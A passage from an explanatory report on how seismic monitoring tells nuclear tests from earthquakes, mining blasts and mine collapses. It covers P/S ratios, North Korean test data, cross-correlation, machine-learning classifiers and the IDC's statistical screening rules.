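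The raw ratio also depends on things that have nothing to do with the cause of the event. High-frequency S waves often fade faster than P waves, so the ratio for the same earthquake can rise with distance until it looks like the ratio of an explosion recorded nearby. The path matters as well. Lg does not survive a long journey through the thin crust beneath a deep ocean, so a station on the far side may record hardly any S waves from an ordinary earthquake. Larger sources also radiate relatively less energy at high frequencies, and the P and S waves need not weaken by the same amount. In principle, the correction subtracts what an earthquake would have produced:

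R = log₁₀(P/S) − E

E is the log₁₀(P/S) expected from an earthquake of the same magnitude, at the same distance and along the same path. An R near zero is normal for an earthquake, and a large positive R points to an explosion. Kim and colleagues found that correcting for distance significantly improved the separation between earthquakes and explosions, particularly when the stations were at very different distances, such as 3 to 17 degrees (about 330 to 1,900 km).

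To calculate E, seismologists need records of many earlier earthquakes in the region, of different sizes and from different directions and distances. To know how large R should be for an explosion, they also need records of explosions. Many regions have too few of one or the other. Around Novaya Zemlya, the tests with usable records had mb values of 4.5 to 6.5, but the useful earthquakes had values of only 3.5 to 4.5. The IDC, which has to treat events the same way everywhere, calculates a P/S score but does not use it to screen events out.

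Where a region has records of both past earthquakes and past nuclear tests, a new event can be compared directly with each. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) examined an event of mb 4.8 close to the Chinese test site. Its waveforms at stations in central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

### Does a small explosion have the same ratio as a large one?

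Most known tests were large and most suspicious events are small, so the method depends on the P/S ratio staying roughly the same at different sizes. But in 1999, Frode Ringdal and colleagues reported that among 16 tests at Novaya Zemlya recorded at NORSAR, the smaller ones had lower P/S ratios. If that holds generally, a small test may have the same ratio as an earthquake, and comparing it with large tests would be misleading.

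Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 of the tests. The effect was strongest at 2 Hz, where log₁₀(P/S) rose by 0.37 for each unit of magnitude. At that rate, the ratio would be about 5.5 times as high for an explosion of mb 6 as for one of mb 4. At 4 Hz, the slope was only 0.04, a change of about 20 percent over the same range. Two small tests strongly influenced the slopes, and they also differed from the others in how they were carried out. According to a Russian list, each was a single explosion, while the other tests consisted of several explosions in separate tunnels.

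Distance may also have contributed, because at 2,280 km the S waves from a weak test hardly rise above the noise. The amplitude measured there is partly noise, which makes the S waves seem too large and the ratio too low. This error is dangerous for a monitor because it makes small explosions look like earthquakes.

Records from China's Lop Nor site were more reassuring. Nine tests of mb 4.9 to 6.2, recorded about 1,850 km away at Borovoye in Kazakhstan, gave slopes of 0.12 to 0.15. For four tests recorded at Makanchi, less than 800 km from the site, the ratio did not increase with magnitude. Kim and colleagues concluded that their regional data did not support a dependence on size. But with a slope of 0.15, the top of the Borovoye range, the ratio would still halve between mb 6 and mb 4. The smallest Lop Nor test in the data was mb 4.9, so the result is weak evidence about an event of mb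 3.

### North Korea's tests and their aftershocks

North Korea's test site is a rare place where the same stations have recorded explosions and natural events at almost the same location. Kitov and Rozhkov compared the six tests of 2006 to 2017 with six small events that followed the last two tests. The tests had mb magnitudes between 4.08 and 6.07, and the aftershocks between about 2.4 and 4.1. Four stations were 370 to 440 km away: the IMS arrays KSRS in South Korea and USRK in Russia, and two stations outside the IMS, MDJ in China and SEHB in South Korea.

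They cut each record into ten-second pieces and measured the average strength of the waves in six frequency bands. Dividing the strength in the piece that contained Pg by the strength in the piece that contained Lg gave the best separation. The table gives these ratios at the three stations that recorded at least five tests, for the lowest band (1–2 Hz) and the highest (6–10 Hz at KSRS, 6–12 Hz at the other two). The January 2016 test has its own column because its result at MDJ was odd. The first test is missing because USRK and MDJ have no data for it.

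| Station and band | Tests of 2009, 2013, September 2016 and 2017 | Test of January 2016 | Six aftershocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KSRS, lowest | 0.53–0.97 | 0.64 | 0.29–1.00 |
| USRK, lowest | 0.81–1.81 | 1.04 | 0.29–0.76 |
| MDJ, lowest | 0.56–1.03 | 0.81 | 0.34–0.94 |
| KSRS, highest | 2.26–2.82 | 2.25 | 0.43–0.89 |
| USRK, highest | 3.04–3.87 | 3.17 | 0.57–1.30 |
| MDJ, highest | 3.28–3.72 | 1.18 | 0.71–1.13 |

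In the lowest band, the ratios of the tests and aftershocks overlap at KSRS and MDJ and nearly touch at USRK. In the highest band, every test at KSRS and USRK has more than twice the ratio of any aftershock. The tests' ratios rise steadily with frequency, while the aftershocks' ratios change much less.

The usual explanation is that earthquakes and explosions make S waves differently. An earthquake's slip generates them over a wide range of frequencies. The cracking and wave conversion around an explosion produce S waves with relatively little high-frequency energy, while the explosion's sudden P wave is rich in high frequencies. But high frequencies fade quickly with distance, and some instruments cannot record them. KSRS takes 20 samples per second, so it records nothing above 10 Hz.

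To combine the stations, Kitov and Rozhkov used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an event lies from the average of a group in units of the group's own scatter:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of the event's ratios at the three stations, m is the list of the group's average ratios, and the matrix S records how much the ratios vary at each station and how much they vary together across stations. With a single station, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the event's ratio and the group's average. Because of S, two stations that usually err together don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

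When the scatter is known and there are three stations, a member of the group has a one in a thousand chance of a D² above 16.2. In one of the two lowest frequency bands, all six aftershocks were within this distance of the average explosion, so they could have been mistaken for tests. At frequencies above 4 Hz, D² was above 100, and in the 6–12 Hz band it was between 21,000 and 27,000. Kitov and Rozhkov concluded that the probability of confusing aftershocks with explosions was negligible.

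The separation is real but less certain than these numbers suggest. The threshold of 16.2 assumes that the scatter of explosions is known exactly, but here it is estimated from only five tests. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, Hotelling's formula, the usual one for small samples, raises the one-in-a-thousand threshold to about 7,200, which only the highest band exceeds. In the 3–6 Hz band, the closest aftershock had a D² of 424, which another explosion would exceed almost 2 percent of the time.

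Kitov and Rozhkov also found no outliers among the five tests, whose distances from their own average ranged from 0.46 to 3.2. But when the average and scatter come from the same five events, none of them can have a distance above 3.2, however unusual it is. The January 2016 test therefore could not be identified as an outlier, even though its high-frequency ratio at MDJ was about a third of the others'.

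The choice of comparison events limits the result further. Kitov and Rozhkov warn that it applies only to aftershocks of the tests and "cannot be directly extrapolated" to ordinary earthquakes in the area. They describe the aftershocks as small, shallow earthquakes that released very little stress, and expect that the wider area may contain natural or artificial events that resemble the explosions much more closely. The largest of the six aftershocks, which followed the 2017 test, may not be an earthquake. Its moment tensor indicated a collapse, and Kim, Schaff and Richards (2018), in *Location and Identification of Seismic Events Around North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, note that it was widely reported to be a collapse of the cavity. All but one of the aftershocks were also smaller than every test, so the comparison cannot fully separate differences due to the type of event from differences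 due to size.

### Why one station can mislead

An inspector with only MDJ's record of the January 2016 test would have measured a ratio of 1.18 in the highest band, close to the highest aftershock ratio at that station (1.13) and far below the ratios of the other tests, which were all above 3.2. KSRS and USRK recorded the same explosion with ratios of 2.25 and 3.17, similar to those of the other tests at each station.

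Such cases are common at short distances. Kong, Walter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination*, used records of small earthquakes and chemical explosions from four experiments in the western United States, from stations within 250 km. They counted a record as an explosion if its P/S ratio was above 1. This rule misclassified about 10 percent of the earthquake records and 35 percent of the explosion records, or about 24 percent overall.

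Part of the cause is that earthquakes radiate unevenly, so a station in a direction where the S waves are weak can measure a P/S ratio typical of an explosion. Rock near the station or along the waves' path can also strengthen one type of wave. Averaging over stations in different directions reduces these errors, and Kong and colleagues cite studies finding that reliable identification may need such averages.

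Monitors often don't have that option with small events. An American official cited a magnitude 2.75 reading from a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away, as evidence of a Chinese test in June 2020, according to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

### Searching for copies of a known event

Before anyone can identify a small event, someone has to find it. An ordinary detector looks for a sudden rise in the strength of the ground motion and misses signals weaker than the noise. Waveform cross-correlation looks for a particular shape instead. The analyst takes the record of an earlier event as a template, slides it along the continuous record, and calculates at each moment how well the two match:

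CC(t) = Σ x(t+i) y(i) / √(Σ x(t+i)² · Σ y(i)²)

Here x is the continuous record, y is the template, and the sums run over the samples in the template. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, 0 means no resemblance, and −1 means a copy turned upside down. Two events at nearly the same place send their waves through the same rock to the same station, so their records share many small details. Noise matches the template at some points and differs from it at others, so its effects mostly cancel over a long template.

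A weak match can be enough to detect an event. When Kitov and Rozhkov searched the KSRS record for the aftershock of September 2016, the best match reached only about 0.09 in absolute value with a later aftershock as the template, and about 0.05 with a nuclear test. Both peaks stood out because noise usually matched much more weakly. To avoid false detections, the search also required several stations to agree on when the event had happened.

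Routine processing at the IDC had found two of the six aftershocks, of magnitudes 4.1 and 3.4. Templates from the nuclear tests found three more, and templates from those five aftershocks found the last, of magnitude about 2.4. IDC analysts confirmed the three events found with the test templates, but left them out of the Reviewed Event Bulletin because only two primary stations had recorded each one.

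Cross-correlation works better with arrays because an analyst can average the matches from all their sensors. *Seismic noise suppression* (Kitov, 2026) describes trials at the IDC in which automatic lists built this way helped analysts find 50 to 100 percent more events of bulletin quality. Kitov also added random noise to an array's record of a Japanese earthquake. The standard method, which adds up the sensors' signals after correcting for the delays between them, failed to detect the earthquake when the noise was about as strong as the signal's peak. Cross-correlation still found it with noise up to ten times as strong. This is a best case because the template was the same earthquake. In a real search, the template comes from a different event and the match is poorer.

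The method is much less useful for finding an event's cause. Nuclear tests served as templates for detecting aftershocks, so an explosion and an aftershock can match well enough for detection. A match mainly shows that the two events happened close together. The degree of similarity does give some evidence of the cause. Kitov and Rozhkov found that the tests generally matched one another far better than they matched the aftershocks, and that three of the aftershocks formed a close group of their own. But a weak match can also mean that the events were a few kilometres apart or that the signal was noisy, so the analyst still has to measure P/S ratios, if the signal is strong enough.

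A search also needs a template from nearby. A new test site won't have one unless earlier earthquakes or mining blasts happened there. Computer-generated templates can partly make up for this, and Kitov reports that they detect events almost as well as real ones.

### Machine learning

Seismologists have trained neural networks to tell earthquakes from explosions since 1990. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the program's answers match the known causes of example events. Early networks received measurements that a seismologist had chosen, such as the strength of certain phases. Many recent ones receive the ground motion itself, in all three directions, or a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the record contains at each frequency over time. These recent networks learn which features are useful.

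*Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with two branches, one for the waveforms and one for the P/S ratio. Its performance measure is the probability that a random explosion receives a higher explosion score than a random earthquake, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When training and test records came from the same four regions, the network scored 0.99 with or without the ratio, while the P/S ratio alone scored 0.872.

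The network performed much worse when trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, though adding the ratio helped. One reason may be that the training set had too few explosions for the network to learn what explosions have in common. The 178,059 explosion records in the set came from only about 90 shots, each recorded at many stations and then copied 21 times with slightly different starting points.

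An examination showed that the network relied mostly on the P and S waves and the part of the record between them, as a seismologist would. In their 2024 study, Kong and colleagues also used physics in training, by penalising the network whenever its answer disagreed with the P/S rule. This did not consistently improve its results in new regions, apparently because the rule was wrong for 24 percent of the records. After they removed those records, the penalised network did better than the plain one in all four regions, though only slightly in one.

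More recent work has raised accuracy, mostly within a single region. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for sorting about 200,000 records from the Pacific Northwest of the United States into earthquakes, explosions, noise and surface events such as rockfalls and avalanches. The best neural networks used spectrograms and were right more than 92 percent of the time. The best random forest, which combines many simple decision trees and works from chosen measurements, reached 89 percent. Kharita and colleagues put all records of an event in either the training set or the test set, so the networks could not score well by recognising events from training. Analysts assigned the labels, and a small share may be wrong.

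Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava (2026), in *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture*, used part of the same collection and built the physics into the network. One branch calculates the total energy of the ground motion and the ratio of vertical to horizontal motion, which tends to be higher for P waves than for S waves. On 900 test records, divided equally among earthquakes, blasts and noise, the results were:

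- 97.56 percent for the network with the physics branch
- 95 percent for a plain network
- 92 percent for a network that applied the P/S rule as a penalty during training
- 45 percent for a simple P/S threshold

The new network confused earthquakes and blasts 17 times, compared with 36 for the plain network. Most of the earthquakes it misclassified were small and shallow, with weak signals.

The 45 percent figure is weak evidence of how well the P/S method would work in actual monitoring. The test used the same threshold for every record and took each answer from one station, without averaging across stations. It also relied on an automatic trigger to find each event first, so some of the errors were failures to detect an event. *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination* (Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison,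 using earthquakes, mine blasts and other mining-related events around Kiruna in northern Sweden. Its neural networks separated any two of the three groups with at least 90 percent accuracy, a level the P/S ratio did not reach.

A network trained on American earthquakes and explosions did worse at Kiruna, with less than 90 percent accuracy on earthquakes and mine blasts. Rathnayaka and colleagues could not say why, since both the rock and the explosions are different. The American explosions were single shots in boreholes near the surface, while the Swedish mine fires many charges in sequence at depths of 800 to 900 metres. A monitor would need to know which difference mattered, because retraining on local earthquakes would help with unfamiliar rock but not with an unfamiliar blasting method.

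A program can also score well by learning where quarries are, since they stay in one place. *Classifying Seismic Events* (2026) reports 99.8 percent accuracy on 30,000 events from the United States Geological Survey catalogue, with depth, magnitude, latitude and longitude as the most important inputs. Learning the locations of quarries is useful for cleaning up an earthquake catalogue, but it would not help identify a secret test at a place with no history of explosions.

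Few of these studies used nuclear explosions, and most of the events were far smaller than those in the IDC's bulletin. The exception is *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination* (Barama and Kong, 2025), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Barama and Kong trained networks on P waves from past nuclear tests and earthquakes, including digitised paper records. They used separate tests for training and evaluation because many tests took place at the same sites. Accuracy was about 90 percent. Including records from regional distances, which varied more than teleseismic ones, lowered it slightly, and adding physical measurements such as the dominant frequency improved it only a little.

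Ninety percent accuracy is far too low for a monitor, because a network that mislabelled one in ten of the events in the 2024 bulletin would produce about 3,500 false alarms.

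## How are mining blasts and mine collapses told apart from tests, and could a test hide among them?

Mining resembles a treaty violation more than any other peaceful activity does, because its blasts are real explosions near the surface and people choose their time and place. Depth can show that many earthquakes were not tests, but it can never show this for a mining event. Mines also cause many of the small seismic events. Arrowsmith, Stump and colleagues note that blasts fired in sequence are common in event catalogues, alongside earthquakes, at magnitude 4 and below. A summary of American research from the 1990s, published by the National Academies, puts most mining events at magnitudes of 3 to 4 and the largest collapses above 5.

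### The pattern that delays leave

When a surface coal mine blasts, the holes in one row may go off less than 25 milliseconds apart, and the rows 50 to 250 milliseconds apart or more. Each charge sends out nearly the same wave, slightly later than the one before. At some frequencies the delay equals a whole number of cycles, so the waves line up and add. At others they cancel. For N equal charges separated by a delay τ, the spectrum of the blast is the spectrum of one charge multiplied by

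M(f) = |sin(πNfτ) / sin(πfτ)|

where f is the frequency. Take ten rows fired 100 milliseconds apart. M reaches its maximum of 10 at 10, 20 and 30 Hz, and falls to zero at every other whole number of hertz. Seismologists call this row of peaks and gaps spectral scalloping. Earthquakes and single charges do not produce it.

Layers of rock can also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, so analysts check whether the pattern stays the same throughout the record. A pattern caused by the sequence of charges should appear in the P waves, the S waves and the scattered waves that follow. Analysts also use the cepstrum, which treats the logarithm of the spectrum as a signal and looks for repetition in it. Evenly spaced peaks show up as a single spike at the delay time. *Systematic Seismic Events Discrimination Methods at the Kenya National Data Centre (N090)* (Mulwa, 2023) lists the cepstrum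 among methods that the centre uses only occasionally, and says it routinely relies on location, depth, mb:Ms and the source mechanism.

The main obstacle is distance. A delay of 25 milliseconds puts the first peak at 40 Hz. An array like KSRS can't record frequencies that high, and they fade quickly on the way to any distant station. Studies of scalloping therefore tend to use nearby stations. For example, *Discrimination between quarry blasts and micro-earthquakes using spectral analysis* (Postema, 2021) used Israeli records from stations 5 to 200 km away.

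Detonators are also imprecise. *Observation and Modeling of Ripple-Fired Explosions at the Centralia Mine, Washington* found that 500-millisecond delays in the holes scattered the firing times by about 3.5 milliseconds, which weakened the peaks in its simulations without removing them. If such errors are random, they lower a peak at 40 Hz by about a third but a peak at 10 Hz by only 2 percent. The same simulations showed a pattern at lower frequencies that depends on the total length of the blast. A two-second blast leaves gaps in the spectrum about every 0.5 Hz. Since low frequencies travel farther, this pattern may be more useful at regional stations.

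An automatic rule can find scalloping, but it is harder to show that the events it selects are blasts. *Discriminating ripple-fire explosions with high frequency (>20 Hz) data* counted an event as a delay-fired blast if its spectrum had at least six strong peaks or deep gaps. The rule selected 251 events, of which 91 were known quarry blasts. The other 160 may also have been blasts, but the count alone is not enough to confirm it.

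### Other clues, and how a single charge defeats them

When an event's spectrum is inconclusive, analysts consider its time and place. Quarries usually blast during working hours, so a small event at a known pit at noon on a weekday is probably a blast. Mine seismologists often label events the same way. Malovichko (2012), in *Discrimination of blasts in mine seismology*, warns that a blast can trigger slip in the surrounding rock that sends out stronger waves than the blast itself. An event at the expected time and place may therefore actually be a small earthquake. A worse weakness for test-ban monitoring is that a tester could choose the same pit and the same hour.

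Other evidence is harder to imitate:

- Repeated blasts at one mine produce similar records, so analysts can compare a new event with the mine's own "fingerprint".
- Surface blasts disturb the air, and infrasound stations can pick them up. A tester would bury the device deeply to trap its radioactive products, which also muffles the sound. The National Academies summary calls the work on combining the two kinds of record preliminary.
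- Delay-fired blasts near the surface send out weaker waves than a single buried charge of the same kind. The difference in amplitude can be as small as a factor of 10 at long periods and as large as a factor of 100 at high frequencies.
- In cast blasting, which throws the rock above a coal seam into the pit, larger blasts last longer. Some also produce waves with periods of about ten seconds.

If the whole charge goes off at once, the scalloping vanishes and the waves become stronger, which leaves little to distinguish the blast from a nuclear test. The location and infrasound still suggest a mining blast, but neither rules out a nuclear device beneath the pit.

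This can happen by accident if lightning strikes the charges, one section sets off the next, or a worker connects the sequence wrongly. According to the summary, such faults occur in about one in 20 heavily instrumented shots, but that figure is one specialist's personal estimate. It is also unclear how many involved enough explosive to alarm a distant monitor.

Mine operators have their own reasons to avoid such accidents, which break the rock poorly and shake the surrounding area. Using less explosive per delay reduces vibration, but the amount must fall by 20 to 50 percent before instruments can measure the effect. Electronic detonators also help because they fire more precisely than traditional ones. Both measures make a mine's signals weaker and easier to recognise at regional stations.

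### Why a collapse can resemble an explosion

Mine collapses also shake the ground. Many are intentional, because some mining methods remove the ore and let the rock above fall. These collapses usually have magnitudes below 3.5. At the White Pine copper mine in Michigan, engineers blasted 72 pillars with 59 tons of explosives, fired in a delayed sequence. The charges produced no strong signals, but regional stations recorded the falling rock at a magnitude of at most 3.1. Accidental collapses can be much larger. One at the Solvay mine in Wyoming in 1995 reached a local magnitude of 5.2.

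Comparing mb with Ms can misclassify a collapse as an explosion because both magnitudes measure how far the ground moves but not in which direction. An ideal collapse as strong and as quick as an explosion would have the same mb and Ms. Real collapses are less regular because the rock falls mainly downwards and may take longer. The National Academies summary notes that they resemble earthquakes on some measures and explosions on others, and that seismologists had studied only a few.

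The direction of the first P movement is more informative, since it is inward for a collapse and outward for an explosion. A few clear inward readings are strong evidence against an explosion. An earthquake produces both inward and outward movements, so ruling one out takes readings from many directions. In a small event, noise may hide the first movement, and analysts then have to fit a moment tensor to the rest of the record.

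Finding a collapse at a site does not always rule out a nuclear test there, because the cavity left by an underground nuclear explosion may itself cave in. This probably happened minutes after North Korea's 2017 test.

### Kiruna and Apatity

Alvizuri and colleagues at the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR compared the IDC's screening with moment tensors for three mining events. The table's last column gives the best-fitting source in degrees, where −90 is a pure collapse.

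| Event | mb | Ms | mb − Ms | IDC category | Best fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kiruna iron mine, Sweden, 18 May 2020 | 4.7 | 3.9 or 3.0 | 0.8 or 1.7 | Not screened out | −50 |
| Crab Orchard limestone mine, Tennessee, 13 August 2021 | 4.0 | None | None | Insufficient data | −70 |
| Near Apatity, Russia, 5 March 2022 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Screened out | −70 |

All three events look like collapses, but each fell into a different screening category. The Tennessee event had no surface-wave magnitude (Ms) because no station supplied a usable measurement of those waves.

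The NORSAR presentation gives two Ms values for Kiruna, 3.9 from 71 stations in the description of the event and 3.0 beside the screening result. Either value leaves mb − Ms above the limit of 0.64, so the event stays on the list. With an Ms of 3.9, the difference is only 0.16 too high to fall on the earthquake side. With an Ms of 3.0, the event's surface waves are as weak for its mb as those of India's 1998 nuclear test, which had a difference of 1.68.

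The moment tensor fits identify the event as a collapse more clearly. With only the sensors from four IMS stations, 288 to 910 km away, the best fit was −36 degrees, already on the collapse side. Adding stations from open networks, bringing the total to 116 sensors between 80 and 1,439 km away, moved it to −50 degrees. The fits used surface waves and no first-motion readings, so the result did not depend on a clear P wave. Alvizuri and colleagues concluded that the IDC should supplement its own stations with open ones. They also say the Kiruna collapse was screened as explosive. This overstates the result, because "not screened out" means only that the rule could not remove the event.

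The best evidence came from inside the mine, where 253 geophones (small ground-motion sensors) recorded about 80,000 aftershocks. These data are not openly available, but a state that wanted to explain such an event could share similar data.

The event near Apatity, on the Kola Peninsula, shows how the allowance for uncertainty works. Its difference of 0.4 is 0.24 below the limit before any allowance. The mb came from 18 stations and the Ms from 27. If individual station readings scatter by 0.25 units, the uncertainty of the difference is

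σ = √(0.25²/18 + 0.25²/27) ≈ 0.08

and 0.4 + 1.96σ comes to about 0.55, still under 0.64. With only four stations for each magnitude, the sum would be about 0.75, and the same event would have stayed on the list.

A blast was an obvious explanation because the event happened at an apatite mine that may be an open pit. The best fit of −70 degrees points to a collapse. The time does too, because 3:13 a.m. in Russia would be an odd hour for an open-pit blast. The Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions in the region for civilian purposes in 1972 and 1984, so the location alone would not have reassured a suspicious government. The IDC's rule correctly screened out the event, but grouped it with earthquakes because the rule has no category for collapses.

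### Notice of large blasts

CTBTO (2025) lists confidence-building measures as one of four parts of the treaty's verification system, along with the monitoring network, consultation between states and on-site inspections. The main measure concerns chemical explosions. *Confidence-Building Measures*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces an American analysis of the rules, which distinguish two cases.

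If someone detonates 300 tonnes or more of TNT-equivalent as a single explosion, the state is to notify the CTBTO, in advance if possible. The notice should cover the place and time, the amount and type of explosive, how it is arranged, and the blast's purpose. For other explosions above 300 tonnes, which the United States understands to include delay-fired blasts, the state is to describe the sites, the activity and the usual frequency, and update this information every year. States may invite CTBTO staff to visit the sites and arrange explosions of any size to calibrate the network.

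A single buried charge of 300 tonnes would have an mb of about 3.5 by the Nevada formula and about 4.1 by the Semipalatinsk one, so the 300-tonne threshold is close to the magnitude at which the IDC starts to screen events. But in hard, cold rock, a single charge of 100 tonnes, which is below the threshold, would reach about 3.7. A state could therefore follow the rules fully and still cause unexplained events.

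All of this is voluntary. The United States originally wanted mandatory notices and said it intended to provide all the information anyway, but many other governments feared the burden and doubted the notices' value. Canadian law includes a duty to report single explosions of 300 tonnes or more, but the text that Justice Canada publishes marks that provision as not in force. One reason may be that the treaty itself has not taken effect. As long as notices are optional, a missing one is only weak evidence.

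Advance notice of a blast is more useful than an explanation afterwards, because a government can fit a later explanation to the published time, place and magnitude. If it gives notice a week before, it has to predict these, and monitors can check the prediction. Events of known cause and position also improve the reference population for that region and help calibrate seismic travel times. But notice does not prove that the explosive was chemical. A dishonest state could announce a chemical charge and fire a nuclear device, unless visitors watched the preparations or sampled the site.

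If doubt arises about an event, the mine may have useful records, since many mines keep a seismograph within a kilometre or two of their blasts. Sharing these records quietly may work better than a formal procedure. The Open Nuclear Network, a research group in Vienna, argues that states build confidence more easily behind the scenes than in public. It cites the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, under which formal requests for clarification became very public.

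### Hiding a test on purpose

A state could also try to hide a nuclear test by firing it at the same time as a large mining blast. Calculations cited in the National Academies summary suggest that a single concentrated explosion can be detected within a delay-fired blast if it contributes more than about 10 percent of their combined energy. To hide a 1 kt test fired in the ordinary way, the mining blast would need at least 9 kt of explosives, 30 times the threshold for notices.

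A nuclear test would also be hard to hide in a mining blast. The device has to be deep enough to contain its radioactivity, while most large mining blasts are near the surface and produce weaker seismic waves for the same energy. The device would explode all at once, so its P wave would have no scalloping. The mine would need a history of similar blasts, because an unusually large one would attract attention. Many workers would also have to notice nothing or keep quiet.

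This argument is weakest for small tests. The 10 percent figure comes from calculations, and detecting the hidden explosion requires good high-frequency records, which distant stations may not have. According to the summary, decoupling, which can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 10 to 100, might also make a test's signal small enough for an ordinary mine blast to mask. The tester would then have to build a suitable cavity and coordinate the test with a working mine without leaving other evidence, which makes the scheme difficult but does not rule it out.

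An earthquake is a less practical cover because the tester cannot choose when it happens. The device would have to stay ready, possibly for years, until a large enough earthquake occurred nearby. The difference in arrival times would also make the explosion hard to hide from every station. Suppose the earthquake is 500 km from the test site and P waves travel at 8 km per second. If the device fires less than about a minute after the earthquake, its P wave arrives first at stations on the side of the test site away from the earthquake, while the record there is still quiet. If it fires later, its P wave reaches stations beyond the earthquake more than two minutes after the earthquake's own, when the strongest P waves have passed. Filtering out low frequencies and using arrays to separate waves by direction can also help recover the explosion's smaller signal.

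An earthquake can still hide evidence of what a smaller event was, as the Afghan earthquake did when it masked the surface waves of Pakistan's second test. A tester who only wanted to leave the cause in doubt could benefit from such a coincidence even if the event itself was detected.

A state could prepare to hide a nuclear test by letting a mine fire single charges regularly, so that monitors became used to suspicious signals from it. An inspection before the test would find only genuine mining, and a test of similar size might then pass as one more badly run blast. The best protection would be to have outsiders observe individual blasts, including some chosen at short notice, but the treaty lets the host state refuse such visits.

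## How are the measurements turned into a decision, and which error does the system prefer?

The IDC adds about 95 events a day to its Reviewed Event Bulletin, far too many to study each one as closely as seismologists studied the Kiruna collapse, so an automatic procedure sorts them as soon as the bulletin comes out. The treaty's protocol calls for the IDC to offer this screening as a service to states and leaves the technical details to an operational manual.

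The approach is older than the treaty. *Multiple discriminant screening procedure for test ban verification*, which used Canada as its example of a monitoring country, argued that worrying about evasion tactics was futile until monitors could identify all natural events of the same size. It proposed screening out the earthquakes first: those under the sea, those deeper than anyone could drill, and those with earthquake-like waves. The IDC's rules on offshore location, depth and mb:Ms do much the same.

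### Scores and categories

According to Villagrán and colleagues, the software first gives every event in the bulletin a category, which produces a second list of the same length. It then leaves out the events in one of the categories to make a third list, the screened bulletin.

The category depends on up to four scores, which cover depth, mb against Ms, hydroacoustic signals, and the regional P/S ratio. A positive score means that the measurement is inconsistent with an explosion by the required margin. If a measurement is missing, the software stores −999 instead of a score. It then applies these rules in order:

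1. If mb is below 3.5, the event is "not considered".
2. If none of the scores exists, the category is "insufficient data".
3. If at least one score exists and none is positive, the event is "not screened out".
4. If any score is positive, the event is "screened out", and the third list omits it.

Only the sign of a score affects the decision. In the cases that Alvizuri and colleagues examined, the event near Apatity scored 0.23 and left the list, while Kiruna scored −2.03 and stayed. An event with a score of −0.01 would have stayed with the same label as Kiruna. The IDC's secure website shows missing scores as 0, so a reader cannot tell a missing measurement from one that fell exactly on the limit.

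Some events never reach screening. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, count 818,394 events that analysts saved in a working list between 2000 and 2020. Only 666,465 of them entered the bulletin, which requires three primary stations and a minimum total weight for the measurements. These rules exclude some small real events in order to keep doubtful ones out. Screening, the next step, makes the opposite tradeoff.

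### The margin for uncertainty

The IDC's surface-wave rule takes an event off the list only if mb − Ms + 1.96σ is below 0.64, where σ is the standard error of the difference. Suppose an event has an mb of 4.4, an Ms of 4.0 and a standard error of 0.2. The difference of 0.4 is below 0.64, but adding 1.96σ raises it to 0.79, so the event stays on the list. To come off the list, it would need a difference below about 0.25. That limit rises to 0.44 with a standard error of 0.1 and to 0.54 with 0.05. If the standard error exceeds 0.33, Ms has to be larger than mb.

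The depth rule has the same form. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos, in *Use of Depth Phases in Event Screening*, give the version that a group of technical experts recommended in May 1999:

D − 2σ_D > 10 km, with σ_D = √(s² + k²)

D is the estimated depth, and s is the uncertainty that the location software calculates for it. The constant k allows for errors that s leaves out, because the IDC's depths were wrong by different amounts in different regions. The value of k is 20 km when the depth comes from arrival times alone and zero when it comes from surface echoes. An event without usable echoes must therefore have an estimated depth of more than 50 km, however precise its arrival times are. If s is 15 km, the requirement rises to 60 km. An earlier version of the software used a k of 40 km, which put the minimum at 90 km.

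Echoes permit a smaller margin, but an analyst can misread them. For an event near Vanuatu on 27 April 1997, the bulletin gave a depth of 82 km based on eight echoes, while an American catalogue gave 42 km. The echoes were real, but the analyst had marked them too late in the record. The result still met the rules in force at the time.

Those rules already required at least three echoes, and the delay between the P wave and its echo had to grow by at least 1.5 seconds between stations 25 and 100 degrees away. The second requirement guards against someone firing two explosions a few seconds apart so that the later P wave could pass for an echo, because the delay between the two would be the same at every station. It also catches errors by analysts who mark any signal that arrives at about the right time as an echo.

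In 1998 these rules removed 138 events with estimated depths between 10 and 50 km. This caused no serious error because none was shallower than 10 km, but the experts still tightened the rules. Each echo now had to be at least twice as strong as the noise, with a delay long enough to imply a depth of more than 50 km. Of 661 events with echoes in the second half of 1999, the new rules removed only 128. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos acknowledged that this discarded much good information. They tried checking the echoes by amplitude instead, which removed 57 of 123 events between 50 and 100 km deep, about as many as the timing rules did (55).

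### Why "explosion" is the hypothesis to reject

The procedure starts with the null hypothesis that an event has the characteristics of an explosion, and removes the event only if the data contradict this. The p-value here is the probability that an explosion would produce a result at least as earthquake-like as the one observed, and the factor of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 2.5 percent. An event stays on the list if its data resemble an explosion or are too poor to show anything.

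Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms|mb Seismic Event Screening*, justify this by the harm the opposite mistake could do. They write that if the IDC screened out a real nuclear test, the consequences could be political, financial or environmental, or could even include deaths through military provocation. A harmless event left on the list takes up some of an analyst's time.

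The choice of hypothesis matters most when the data are ambiguous. Suppose the IDC started from "earthquake" instead, and listed an event only if the data contradicted that with the same margin. The condition for listing it would be

mb − Ms − 1.96σ > 0.64

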